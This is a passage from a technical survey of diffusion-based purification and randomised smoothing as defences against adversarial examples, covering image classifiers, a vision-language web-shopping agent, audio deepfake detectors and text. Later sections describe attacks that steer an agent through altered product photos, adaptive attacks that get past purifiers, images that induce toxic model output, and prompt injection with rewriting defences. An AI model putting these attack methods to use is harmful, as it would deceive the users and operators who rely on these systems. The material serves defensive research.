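Wang, Fu and colleagues consider an attacker who needs to succeed only once, for example when logging in with someone else's face. Kassis and colleagues add spam, phishing and child-abuse-image filters, where a sender can retry indefinitely and the filter may keep no record of earlier attempts. For such services, the chance that the defence fails on any one draw matters less than whether the attacker can keep trying.

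Du and colleagues define the defence differently. For them, the defended classifier is the average prediction over all possible draws,

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(T(x))\right] ,$$

where $T$ is the random purifier. Individual draws are then only noisy measurements of $F$, and a failed one is no more a break than one wrong answer in an opinion poll. They approximate the average with 50 draws. In three repetitions on the same 60 images, single-draw accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33%, while the 50-draw figure stayed between 55.00% and 58.33%.

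They object in particular to counting the first failure during an attack. To show the effect, they re-ran DiffAttack, saved its images and purified them afresh. DiffPure's accuracy was 55.49% with one draw and 61.57% with 50, compared with the published 46.88%. Their own attack, scored the same way, reduced accuracy to 42.75%.

Liu and Wei (2025) set the strictest standard in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, counting robustness as genuine only if it remains when the attacker knows the random numbers used in purification. They class the rest as gradient masking that EOT can't remove. This differs from the usual sense of "masking", which implies that a better attack would find the right gradient. No attacker could find it here, because the service doesn't generate the random numbers until it purifies the image.

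Most of this disagreement is about which system to measure. A service that purifies each image once and returns the label should report accuracy over as many submissions as it permits, using fresh draws of the finished image. A service that averages 50 draws can ignore isolated failures because users never see them. An operator that runs the purifier once per image cannot validly quote the robustness of the average. Fresh draws are also hard to prevent. A service could derive its random numbers from the image and a secret key, so that identical submissions always got the same answer, but an attacker could still get a new draw by changing one pixel value by 1/255.

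### Smooth changes that survive the vote

With majority voting over 128 draws, DiffPure still classified nearly half of the images correctly under perturbations of up to 8/255. Ordinary attacks alter each pixel value almost independently of its neighbours, which produces fine grain that a denoiser removes well. Kassis and colleagues then switched to a low-frequency attack, which makes changes that extend smoothly over many pixels.

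The attack passes the image through a chain of filters, each of which replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. Unlike an ordinary blur, which uses the same weights everywhere, these filters have separate weights for each pixel, which the attack adjusts to cause a misclassification. A second set of weights reduces mixing across edges, where blurring would be obvious. The attack can also directly alter pixel values before filtering, and the filters then spread the alteration to neighbouring pixels.

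DiffPure's noise level may explain why this works. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.322 for each pixel value, while an 8/255 change amounts to 0.059. Averaging over a block of 8 × 8 pixels reduces the noise to 0.040 but leaves a uniform change at 0.059. Any large pattern survives the noise in some form. A smooth one also resembles the shading of a real photograph, so the denoising network is unlikely to remove it.

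In place of an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attack limits LPIPS, a distance that compares two images by the responses they produce in a trained vision network. It minimises

$$\ell(x_{\text{adv}}) + c \cdot \max\{\text{LPIPS}(x, x_{\text{adv}}) - 0.05,\; 0\} ,$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier is wrong after purification. The second term is zero as long as the distance is within 0.05, a threshold that earlier work had used for changes people don't notice. The constant $c$ is large enough to make exceeding it very costly, and the attack discards any image that does.

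Under majority voting, DiffPure's accuracy was 2.73% and 3.13% with two CIFAR-10 classifiers and 0% with all three ImageNet classifiers. GDMP's accuracy was between 0% and 0.39%. The votes used 128 draws on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet.

These figures aren't directly comparable to the 47.72% for AutoAttack. The low-frequency attack may change some pixel values by far more than 8/255, so its success comes from both a better choice of pattern and a different, possibly larger, perturbation budget. The figures do show that voting protects against the particular perturbations attackers tend to use under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, and that an attacker who only needs to avoid notice can use other kinds.

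### Compared with adversarial training

When DiffPure appeared, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was measured at 70.64%, compared with 65.24% for the best comparable adversarially trained network. When the attack uses exact gradients, DiffPure's robust accuracy is 42.75% averaged over 50 draws and 47.72% by majority vote over 128, about 17 to 22 points below that network. That network predates DiffPure, and the gap to any stronger one trained since would be wider. DiffPure is about as robust as the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017, which has 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy is higher, at 93.33% over 50 draws compared with 87.14%.

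The difference is smaller in other settings. On ImageNet, the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the original comparison scored 37.89%, while Du and colleagues measured 22% for DiffPure on a sample of 100 images. For DeiT-S, adversarial training scored 35.50% and DiffPure scored 32.81% by majority vote, which is within the margin of error. Under an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure averaged 77.65% over 50 draws, almost the same as adversarial training's 78.32%. This result is less settled, because *DiffAttack* reports 64.06% for DiffPure at the same budget, though with looser scoring.

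Nie and colleagues measured purification's other advantage, its robustness to several types of attack, before anyone had exact gradients, so its current size is unknown. The low-frequency attack threatens both purification and adversarial training. Kassis and colleagues also tried it on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, apparently with DiffPure in front of it, and robust accuracy fell to 0.78%.

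## Guaranteed robustness from adding noise and denoising

Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks can only give an upper bound. It adds noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. This resembles purification with a majority vote, except that a theorem converts the vote count into a radius within which no perturbation can change the label. *DiffSmooth* (2023) stresses that this guarantee holds whatever attack algorithm someone uses.

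### From votes to a radius

Let $f$ be any classifier and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the added Gaussian noise. The smoothed classifier returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give to a noisy copy:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\left(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\right), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I) .$$

Suppose $f$ returns the top class with probability at least $p_A$, which is more than one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that $g(x+\delta) = g(x)$ for every perturbation $\delta$ with

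$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p_A) .$$

$\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the inverse normal function: a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies below its mean plus $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations.

The proof considers the worst case. Noisy copies of $x$ form a Gaussian cloud around $x$, and noisy copies of $x+\delta$ form the same cloud moved by $\delta$. All we know is that $f$ returns the top class, say "cat", for a share $p_A$ of the first cloud. The second cloud contains the fewest cats if the cat region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, so that the attacker's step leads straight towards it. That boundary lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ away from $x$. After the step, the share of cats is

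$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary. For any other shape of cat region, the attacker does no better. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about $f$.

The method estimates $p_A$ because it can't be computed exactly for a neural network. It uses 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on that class's probability with 99.9% confidence. Even if all $n$ copies used for the bound get the same label, the bound is only $0.001^{1/n}$, so 10,000 copies can certify a radius of at most $3.2\sigma$, and 100,000 at most $3.8\sigma$.

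### What a certificate covers

If $\sigma = 0.5$ and the lower bound is 0.99, the radius is about 1.16, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 2.33$. On a 224 × 224 colour image with pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker could move one value across its whole range, or change 5,000 of the 150,528 values by 4/255 each, and the label would provably stay the same.

But an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change all the values at once, and the $\ell_2$ length is then

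$$\frac{4}{255} \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 6.1 ,$$

more than five times the radius. Even changing every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, gives a length of 1.5. The certificate therefore doesn't cover the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget for ImageNet. An attack at that distance may still fail, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. Certifying a radius of 6.1 with 100,000 copies would require a $\sigma$ of about 1.6, which is larger than the whole range of pixel values.

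A certificate also doesn't mean the label is correct. If a service receives an image and certifies a radius of 1.16 around it, any original within that distance would have received the same label, so an attacker limited to smaller changes can't have altered the label. The classifier may still have been wrong about the original. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can create security risks.

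### Denoising before the vote

The radius grows with $p_A$, so the classifier has to recognise noisy images, which ordinary classifiers do badly. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) kept the existing classifier and put a custom-trained denoiser in front of it. The theorem still applies, because $f$ can be any function, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

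Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with an off-the-shelf diffusion model. They only had to match the two kinds of noise. Smoothing adds noise to the image at full contrast, whereas a diffusion model expects $\sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$. They therefore choose the time $t$ at which

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-a_t}{a_t}$$

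and multiply the noisy image by $\sqrt{a_t}$. The network then runs once, and the classifier labels its estimate of the clean image.

On ImageNet, this approach classified 71.1% of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5, compared with 33% for the custom denoiser. Training on many noise levels explains part of the improvement. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with $\sigma = 0.5$, the classifier labeled 60.1% of noisy images correctly when the denoiser was trained only at that noise level, and 72.3% when it was trained on the full range.

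### Why one step can beat many

A full reverse process makes sharper pictures than a single step, but the certificate depends on nearly every noisy copy getting the same correct label. The network already has all the available information about the original at the first step. Each further step of an ordinary random sampler adds fresh noise, and the network invents detail to replace what the noise destroyed. Carlini and colleagues show heavily noised photographs that stay blurred but recognisable after one step, while the full process turns them into convincing pictures of something else.

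The fresh noise seems to matter more than the number of steps. When Carlini and colleagues used a deterministic sampler with 35 network runs, a Wide-ResNet's accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images at $\sigma = 0.5$ rose from 64.0% to 73.0%. For a larger classifier that is less affected by blur, accuracy rose only from 71.6% to 73.1%.

*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) keeps the random steps and uses voting to reduce the variability they cause. It runs a ten-step reverse process 40 times on each noisy copy and takes the most common label, which then counts as one vote in the outer count over noisy copies. If one run gives the right label 80% of the time for every noisy copy, and all the errors are the same wrong label, an inner vote over five runs raises $p_A$ from 0.80 to 0.94 and the radius from $0.84\sigma$ to $1.57\sigma$.

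Xiao and colleagues certified 67.0% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.0, compared with 59.8% when they ran the one-step method. Without the inner vote, adding steps lowered certified accuracy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that increasing the number of inner votes from one to five raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy, presumably because voting also makes the system more consistent on images it tends to get wrong.

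Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) report less favourable results for DensePure in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, where they ran it with five steps and five inner votes. DensePure beat one-step denoising at a radius of 0.5 (64.6% against 61.0%) but lost at 1.0 (38.4% against 41.4%) and at every larger radius they tried. It took 52 minutes to certify one image, compared with just under four for one-step denoising.

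### Classifying with the diffusion model itself

A diffusion classifier needs no separate classifier, so it replaces the existing model instead of protecting it. It uses a diffusion network that takes a class label as an extra input. If the picture shows a cat, the network should remove noise more accurately when the label is "cat" than when it is "dog". The score of class $y$ is therefore the negative of the reconstruction error, added up over noise levels with weights $w_t$:

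$$s_y(x) = -\sum_t w_t\; \mathbb{E}\left\| h(x_t, t, y) - x \right\|^2 ,$$

where $h$ is the network's estimate of the clean image.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, first prove a limit on how fast the resulting class probabilities can change with the input. That alone guarantees some robustness, but the radius can never exceed 0.39, and in their tests it averaged 0.156. They obtained larger radii by adapting the classifier to noisy images and then applying randomised smoothing. These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10:

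| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising (Carlini and colleagues) | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| DensePure (Xiao and colleagues) | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Diffusion classifier (Chen and colleagues) | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

The guaranteed 70.7% at a radius of 0.5 is only about seven points below the unguaranteed 77.65% that DiffPure averaged under attack at the same $\ell_2$ budget.

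With 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten classes, a single image needs 100 million network runs by multiplication, though Chen and colleagues put the number at a billion. For ImageNet's thousand classes, they quickly discard the unlikely ones and compare the rest more carefully. On images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, they certified 38.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 32.8% at 1.0.

### Recent results on ImageNet

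The best recent results come from training the classifier to handle the denoiser's mistakes. The denoiser's one-step estimate equals the clean image plus $\sigma(\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta)$, where $\varepsilon_\theta$ is its prediction of the noise $\varepsilon$, so when the noise level $\sigma$ is high, even small prediction errors distort the image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) searches for the noise that produces the most confusing denoised images and fine-tunes the classifier on them. Lei and colleagues go further and train one network to classify noisy images without a separate denoiser.

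| Method | What needs training | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Classifier | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | Nothing | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Nothing | 77.8% | 67.0% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| Lei and colleagues | Whole model | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | Not reported |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | Classifier (fine-tuning) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

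Some of the differences between rows come from the classifiers used. Hedayatnia and colleagues used a much smaller classifier than Xiao and colleagues, and without their fine-tuning it reached only 62% at a radius of 0.5 and 13% at 3.0. They tested 100 images, so each figure has a standard error of four or five points, and their results are statistically indistinguishable from DensePure's. But their method needs one diffusion run per noisy copy, whereas DensePure needs 400. Lei and colleagues' model has lower accuracy at small radii, but one version certifies an image in six seconds.

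### Why a better attack can't break the certificate

Certification doesn't involve an attack, so inaccurate gradients can't make the defense look more robust than it is. The evaluator adds random noise to a clean image many times and counts the predicted labels. The theorem then covers every perturbation shorter than $R$, including any an attacker could find with exact gradients. A weak denoiser or classifier lowers $p_A$ and shrinks the radius, but the guarantee still holds within that smaller radius.

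DiffPure also adds Gaussian noise, and a majority vote over its draws makes it a smoothed classifier, because the theorem allows $f$ to be random and to include any number of denoising steps. But DiffPure adds too little noise to guarantee robustness to perturbations of 8/255. At its usual setting for CIFAR-10, $t^* = 0.1$, the noise is equivalent to a $\sigma$ of 0.17 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Even a unanimous vote over 100,000 draws would certify a radius of only 0.65, while a perturbation of 8/255 can have a length of 1.74. The evidence for DiffPure's robustness at that budget therefore came only from the attacks people had tried.

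The guarantee requires the random numbers to stay secret until the service uses them. The theorem concerns the probability over all possible noise, but a service votes over a finite sample. If an attacker knew the 100 noise patterns, the vote would be a fixed function, and they could search for a perturbation that defeats it. Liu and Wei's test, in which the attacker knows the purifier's random numbers, would therefore void this guarantee too. Repeated submissions are less of a problem than for ordinary purifiers, because Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains when the vote is close. This keeps the chance of returning a label other than the smoothed classifier's below a chosen limit, such as 0.1% per submission.

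### What the guarantee costs

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies, using an ordinary-sized network and no denoiser. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 validation images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. A service that only needs labels can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. Using 10,000 copies reduced abstentions to 1%. An attacker can also force the classifier to abstain by making the vote nearly even, which takes a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius.

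Clean accuracy falls as the noise increases. The ImageNet classifier that Carlini and colleagues used is 88.6% accurate on its own. With noise and denoising, its accuracy was 82.8% at $\sigma = 0.25$, 77.1% at 0.5 and 60.0% at 1.0. An operator who chooses $\sigma = 0.25$ to lose the least accuracy can't certify any radius above 0.8 with 10,000 noisy copies.

Recent work tries to reduce both drawbacks. *RRISE* explores estimating the radius for a new image without running the network thousands of times. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) approximates the network as linear near each input, and reports nearly ten times faster certification and higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the noise level between images and still uses a diffusion model as the denoiser. The proof compares two clouds of the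 same width, so the formula for the radius would no longer hold if an attacker's change to the image could also change $\sigma$.

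## Purification for web agents, speech and text

Most of the purifiers described so far cleaned photographs of a single object for a classifier. An AI agent that shops on the web instead works from screenshots with many elements, where one product photo or a few letters can determine what it does. Sellers supply the product photos, so an attacker can supply one too.

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, published in November 2026, Lin, Guo and colleagues tested purifiers in front of such an agent. The agent runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Their test protocol, AgenticPure, has two tasks. In the web shop task, the agent sees a 960 × 540 pixel page with five product cards and must pick the one the user asked for. In TextVQA, it answers questions about photographs that contain writing.

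On a shop page, the attacker alters the photo on one incorrect product card so that the agent picks that card. The attacker may change pixel values by up to 64/255, a quarter of their range, which is enough to be visible. Two annotators still identified the products in the altered photos at least as accurately as in the originals. On TextVQA, the attacker may change the whole photograph by up to 8/255. The main tests are grey-box, but another test uses an attacker who knows the purifier and optimises the perturbation through it.

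Websites often shrink and compress uploaded photos, which can destroy a delicate perturbation. Lin and colleagues therefore optimised some perturbations, which they call web-hardened, to survive random compression, rescaling, noise and blur. They used 250 TextVQA questions, 200 unaltered shop pages and 60 attacked ones, then repeated the main tests on up to 1,000 new questions and 300 new pages.

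### What resizing destroys

The diffusion model in these purifiers handles images of 256 × 256 pixels, and earlier purifiers shrink every input to that size. This does little harm to a photograph of a dog, but a page 960 pixels wide shrinks by a factor of 3.75, so a letter 8 pixels wide ends up about 2 pixels wide. The alternative is to cut the full-size image into overlapping tiles, purify each one and blend them back together.

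Lin and colleagues compared resizing with tiling, using a four-step version of Divide-and-Conquer, the purifier that adds more noise to influential regions. On unaltered TextVQA photographs, resizing lowered the agent's accuracy by 35.7 percentage points, while tiling lowered it by 4.0. On the new questions, the drops were 41.5 and 5.9 points. The drops were smaller on the shop pages, at 16.5 and 3.0 points, presumably because a product photo is much larger than a letter.

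The 4.0 figure depends on a vote over 20 purified copies of each photograph. Without the vote, the average purified copy lowered the score by 10.8 points, so a service that purifies each image once should expect to lose about 11. Tiling was also less successful with an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Resizing lowered that model's TextVQA score by 58.8 points, and tiling still lowered it by 26.5.

### Cheap transformations as a baseline

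Instead of running the diffusion model, an operator could compress the image, reduce the number of brightness levels or add random noise. These methods take almost no computation, so a purifier has to beat them to be worth running. For a fair comparison, Lin and colleagues choose a setting for each simple method that lowers clean accuracy no more than the purifier does.

On the 60 attacked shop pages, the four-step purifier kept 85.0% accuracy against web-hardened perturbations. The cheap methods kept at most 40.0%. With no defence, these perturbations made the agent pick the attacker's card on 37 of the 60 pages. The table adds the results for the full set of grey-box perturbations and for an adaptive attack, taking the worst case for each page:

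| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Grey-box, worst case | Adaptive, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step purifier | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Same, with more noise outside the mask | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Fixed noise level, $t^* = 0.2$ | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise, standard deviation 16/255 | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |

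(A worst case shouldn't be higher than the result for web-hardened perturbations alone. The 2.5-point difference for the four-step purifier is probably an effect of fresh random draws.)

Stronger compression protects better but degrades the page. JPEG at quality 10 kept 68.3% accuracy in the grey-box test but lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by 7.5 points.

JPEG can undo a perturbation exactly, which is why it often looks good in simple tests. It splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, converts each block to frequency coefficients, and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of some step $Q$. Let $c$ be a coefficient of the clean image, $r$ its distance from the nearest multiple of $Q$, and $d$ the attacker's change. The stored value stays the same whenever

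$$|d| < \frac{Q}{2} - |r| .$$

For example, if $Q = 16$ and $c = 35$, JPEG stores 32, and any change smaller than 5 disappears. An attacker who expects compression can make fewer, larger changes that cross the rounding boundaries. The formula predicts what share of coefficients JPEG will restore, but that share correlated only weakly with robust accuracy (0.19 on TextVQA and 0.26 on shop pages).

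The attacker doesn't need to know the exact compression setting, either. On TextVQA photographs with a perturbation budget of 8/255, JPEG compression at quality 20 kept accuracy at 66.9% against perturbations built to survive qualities between 60 and 95. When Lin and colleagues added one perturbation built to survive qualities down to 10, accuracy fell to 57.1%.

### Attacking through the purifier

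For the adaptive attack, Lin and colleagues used checkpointing to compute gradients through every denoising step, and BPDA to handle JPEG's rounding. They averaged two random draws at each of 60 steps. The four-step purifier lost 30 points, and JPEG lost most of the little robustness it had. Lin and colleagues also cite PRAC, an earlier attack on the same model. It succeeded 93.3% of the time without a defence and 21.6% with JPEG at quality 75. Optimising the attack through the compression raised its success rate to 53.3%.

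Like any measured robust accuracy, these figures are upper bounds, and a longer test showed that the attack had not reached full strength. When Lin and colleagues continued it to 180 steps and added a restart on 20 of the pages, accuracy dropped from 95.0% to 80.0% for the fixed-noise purifier and from 97.5% to 95.0% for the four-step purifier. Accuracy was much higher in this check than in the table, presumably because the check followed one kind of perturbation instead of taking the worst of several. In another check, on ten pages, raising the budget from 8/255 to 24/255 made almost no difference, which is a warning sign of a failing attack. The sample also limits precision, since the 95% interval for the 57.5% figure runs from 45% to 70%.

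The purifier that adds more noise outside the mask lost only about eight points. The extra noise may protect the agent, or it may just make the gradient harder to follow. This experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Why estimating the attack did not help

For the shop agent, neither Divide-and-Conquer's mask nor SSNI's estimated noise level clearly improved on fixed noise, and the tests on new pages confirmed this.

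On the tiles over an attacked photo, a smooth perturbation raised SSNI's estimated level by only about 1%, because the estimator could hardly distinguish it from ordinary shading. SSNI's level averaged 0.048 on attacked pages. A fixed level of 0.175 reduced clean accuracy no more than SSNI did, and was 17.9 points more accurate on 273 new attacked pages. Removing Divide-and-Conquer's mask lowered accuracy on those pages by 1.6 points, which is within the sampling error.

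Knowing the location wouldn't preserve much accuracy anyway. When Lin and colleagues blanked the photo of the requested product, the agent picked correctly 21.0% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed among the five cards. The agent therefore depends on the same photos that the attacker alters and the purifier damages. Purifying only the photos reduced clean accuracy as much as purifying the whole page, while purifying everything else reduced it by less than one point.

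### DiffCAP and DiffPure-VLM

Two earlier purifiers for vision-language models approach the noise level differently. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, propose DiffCAP, which looks for the smallest sufficient amount of noise. It adds noise in small steps and, after each one, runs an image encoder $\phi$ that summarises the picture as a list of numbers, its embedding. It stops when two successive embeddings are nearly the same,

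$$\cos\left(\phi(x_t), \phi(x_{t+\Delta})\right) \ge 0.96 ,$$

and then denoises the image.

DiffCAP preserves more detail than DiffPure. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older vision-language model, accuracy on unaltered TextVQA photographs was 37.1% without a defence, 28.3% with DiffCAP and 20.9% with DiffPure. Under an attack at 2/255 that did not account for the purifier, accuracy was 0.5% without a defence, 29.0% with DiffCAP and 22.0% with DiffPure. DiffCAP was also about twice as fast as DiffPure, at 1.1 seconds per image.

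Fu and colleagues prove that enough noise will restore the original label, but their proof uses the randomised-smoothing theorem, which requires far more noise than DiffCAP adds. DiffCAP usually stops adding noise before the level reaches 0.075. Even if 99% of noisy copies got the right label at that level, the theorem would only cover perturbations up to an $\ell_2$ length of 0.30, but changing every value of a 224 × 224 image by 2/255 produces a perturbation of length 3.0.

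The stopping rule can also fail because an embedding can be stable and wrong. On the attacked shop pages, DiffCAP kept 30.0% accuracy in the grey-box test. This was hardly better than no defence, since the same perturbations fooled the undefended agent on 43 of the 60 pages. Lin and colleagues tried five versions of the rule, with different encoders and thresholds, and the best kept 35.0%. These perturbations were much larger than DiffCAP was designed for. At 8/255 on TextVQA photographs, DiffCAP kept 60.6%, still well below the four-step purifier's 87.6%.

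Fu and colleagues found that DiffCAP lost little performance in their own adaptive test, which used 100 images per dataset and 50 attack steps. The test is weak evidence of robustness because it relied on BPDA, which only approximates gradients. Lin and colleagues used exact gradients and reduced DiffCAP's accuracy from 25% to 10% on a subset of 20 shop pages.

DiffPure-VLM removes only part of the perturbation and trains the model to tolerate the rest. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, studied images that make a model produce toxic text. They found that purifying these images at a low noise level ($t^* = 0.05$) left a residue whose values were distributed much like Gaussian noise, so they fine-tuned the model's image encoder to tolerate Gaussian noise and put DiffPure in front of it. Unlike purification alone, this requires changing the model, although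 the fine-tuning took only about three hours on one graphics processor.

They measured the share of answers to provocative prompts that a toxicity classifier flagged:

| Fine-tuned model | Unaltered image | Adversarial image, 32/255 | Same image after purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 29.9% | 70.6% | 33.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 43.6% | 62.5% | 43.9% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 16.0% | 53.7% | 13.6% |

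Purification brought toxicity back to about the level for unaltered images. Both steps mattered, because MiniGPT-4 without the fine-tuning still gave toxic answers 45.5% of the time after purification, compared with 34.8% for an unaltered image. But the attack in these tests was not designed to get past the purifier. Although the residue resembles Gaussian noise, it could still contain the attacker's pattern, because the distribution of values doesn't determine how they are arranged across the image. DiffPure-VLM also shrinks its input to 256 × 256 pixels, which would be a serious problem for an agent that has to read text.

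### Speech and fake voices

Diffusion purifiers for sound were first developed for speech recognition. AudioPure cleans recordings of single-word commands, and WavePurifier extends the idea to longer recordings by treating frequency bands separately. Both are designed to keep the words intelligible. But fake-voice detectors rely on faint traces left by speech synthesis, which a purifier may erase.

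*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, an October 2026 paper by Kayhan and Yan, tries to avoid this damage by purifying only suspicious clips. The attacker starts with a fake clip and alters it slightly so that the detector accepts it as genuine. The defence, DGAP, works in three stages:

1. It purifies the clip lightly and measures how far the detector's score for "genuine" falls.
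2. If the fall is unusually large compared with unaltered clips, it flags the clip. Otherwise, the detector judges the original clip.
3. It purifies flagged clips strongly, and the detector judges the result.

The reasoning is that an adversarial perturbation is fragile, so even light purification should change the score, while an ordinary clip should score about the same as before. If $s$ is the detector's score, $v$ the clip and $\hat{v}$ the lightly purified copy, DGAP flags the clip when

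$$s(v) - s(\hat{v}) > \mu + \gamma \sigma ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of this difference on unaltered clips, and $\gamma$ sets how cautious the gate is. The purifier itself is an image diffusion model that Kayhan and Yan fine-tuned on spectrograms, pictures of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. It was trained on both real and fake speech, so that it would not treat every trace of synthesis as something to remove.

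The table gives equal error rates for two detectors under an $\ell_\infty$ attack. The equal error rate is the share of fakes a detector accepts when its threshold is set so that it rejects the same share of genuine clips. A coin toss would score 50%. Quantisation, a low-compute baseline, rounds the recording's loudness values.

| Detector and defence | No attack | Attack that ignores the defence | Adaptive attack |
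|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, no defence | 1.17% | 61.92% | 64.17% |
| AASIST, purify every clip | 4.11% | 9.17% | 26.67% |
| AASIST, DGAP | 1.83% | 4.25% | 25.00% |
| AASIST, quantisation | 4.08% | 4.08% | 16.67% |
| RawGAT-ST, no defence | 1.25% | 21.04% | 23.33% |
| RawGAT-ST, purify every clip | 3.17% | 9.25% | 14.17% |
| RawGAT-ST, DGAP | 1.67% | 4.33% | 13.33% |
| RawGAT-ST, quantisation | 2.17% | 9.16% | 20.00% |

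The gate helps on unaltered clips because most of them skip strong purification. Its advantage under attack almost disappears once the attacker knows about the gate. DGAP flagged over 90% of adversarial clips when the attack ignored the defence, but only about a third under the adaptive attack, because the attacker found perturbations that kept the fall in score just below the threshold.

The adaptive test used 120 fake and 120 genuine clips, so DGAP and purifying everything differ by one or two clips in 120. The attack also relied on BPDA and ran for only 20 steps. The true error rates are probably higher, and Kayhan and Yan concede that a longer attack could raise them. On AASIST, plain rounding did better than either diffusion method.

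Purification does not seem to protect some detectors of AI-generated images. These detectors run an image through a diffusion model and measure the reconstruction error, which is usually smaller for generated images than for real ones. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) reduced the accuracy of three such detectors to nearly zero at a budget of 8/255, and report that neither adversarial training nor diffusion purification solved the problem. They attribute this to the reconstruction error being so faint that even a small perturbation can hide it. Purification may also interfere with detection directly, because it passes real photographs through a diffusion model too.

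### Text has no small noise

Image purifiers depend on noise that can blur an attack while leaving the content recognisable. Text can't be changed as gradually, because a sentence is a sequence of words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes one of these pieces, and removing a "not" reverses the meaning. A language model converts each piece into a list of numbers, and a purifier could add noise to those, but the result would usually match no word, and the purifier would have to work inside the model. *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) therefore argues that the standard image methods can't transfer directly, and uses a large language model to rewrite the text instead.

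In text, masking words is the nearest equivalent to adding noise. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) introduced a method that masks some words and has a language model fill the gaps to produce several recovered versions. *MaskPure* (2024) similarly masks random words in several copies of the text, refills them, classifies each copy and takes a vote.

Suppose an attack depends on three particular word substitutions, and the defense hides 30% of the words in each copy at random. The chance that a copy hides at least one of the three is $1 - 0.7^3$, or 66%, so the vote will often defeat an attack that needs all of them. The chance of hiding all three is under 3%. Hiding more words would remove more of the attack but also more of the author's text, as a higher noise level does for an image. The 2022 method addressed only word-substitution attacks on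 small fine-tuned models.

Paraphrasing rewrites the whole text at once. Back-translation has a similar effect. It translates a text into another language and back, which changes the wording but mostly preserves the meaning. Both methods can break an attack that depends on an exact string of characters. They are much less suited to prompt injection, in which someone plants malicious instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read, because a faithful paraphrase preserves what the instructions mean.

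Rewriters for agents therefore try to remove instructions while keeping information. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, includes a rewriter that is meant to return only neutral facts but copy code, file paths and numbers exactly. Soft Instruction Control, described in *No More, No Less* (2026), rewrites everything that an agent's tools return. It first adds a harmless instruction to the text, and if that instruction remains after the rewrite, it treats the rewrite as failed and stops the agent. *CommandSans* (2025) uses a small classifier to mark the instructions and deletes only those.

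### What rewriting costs and what it stops

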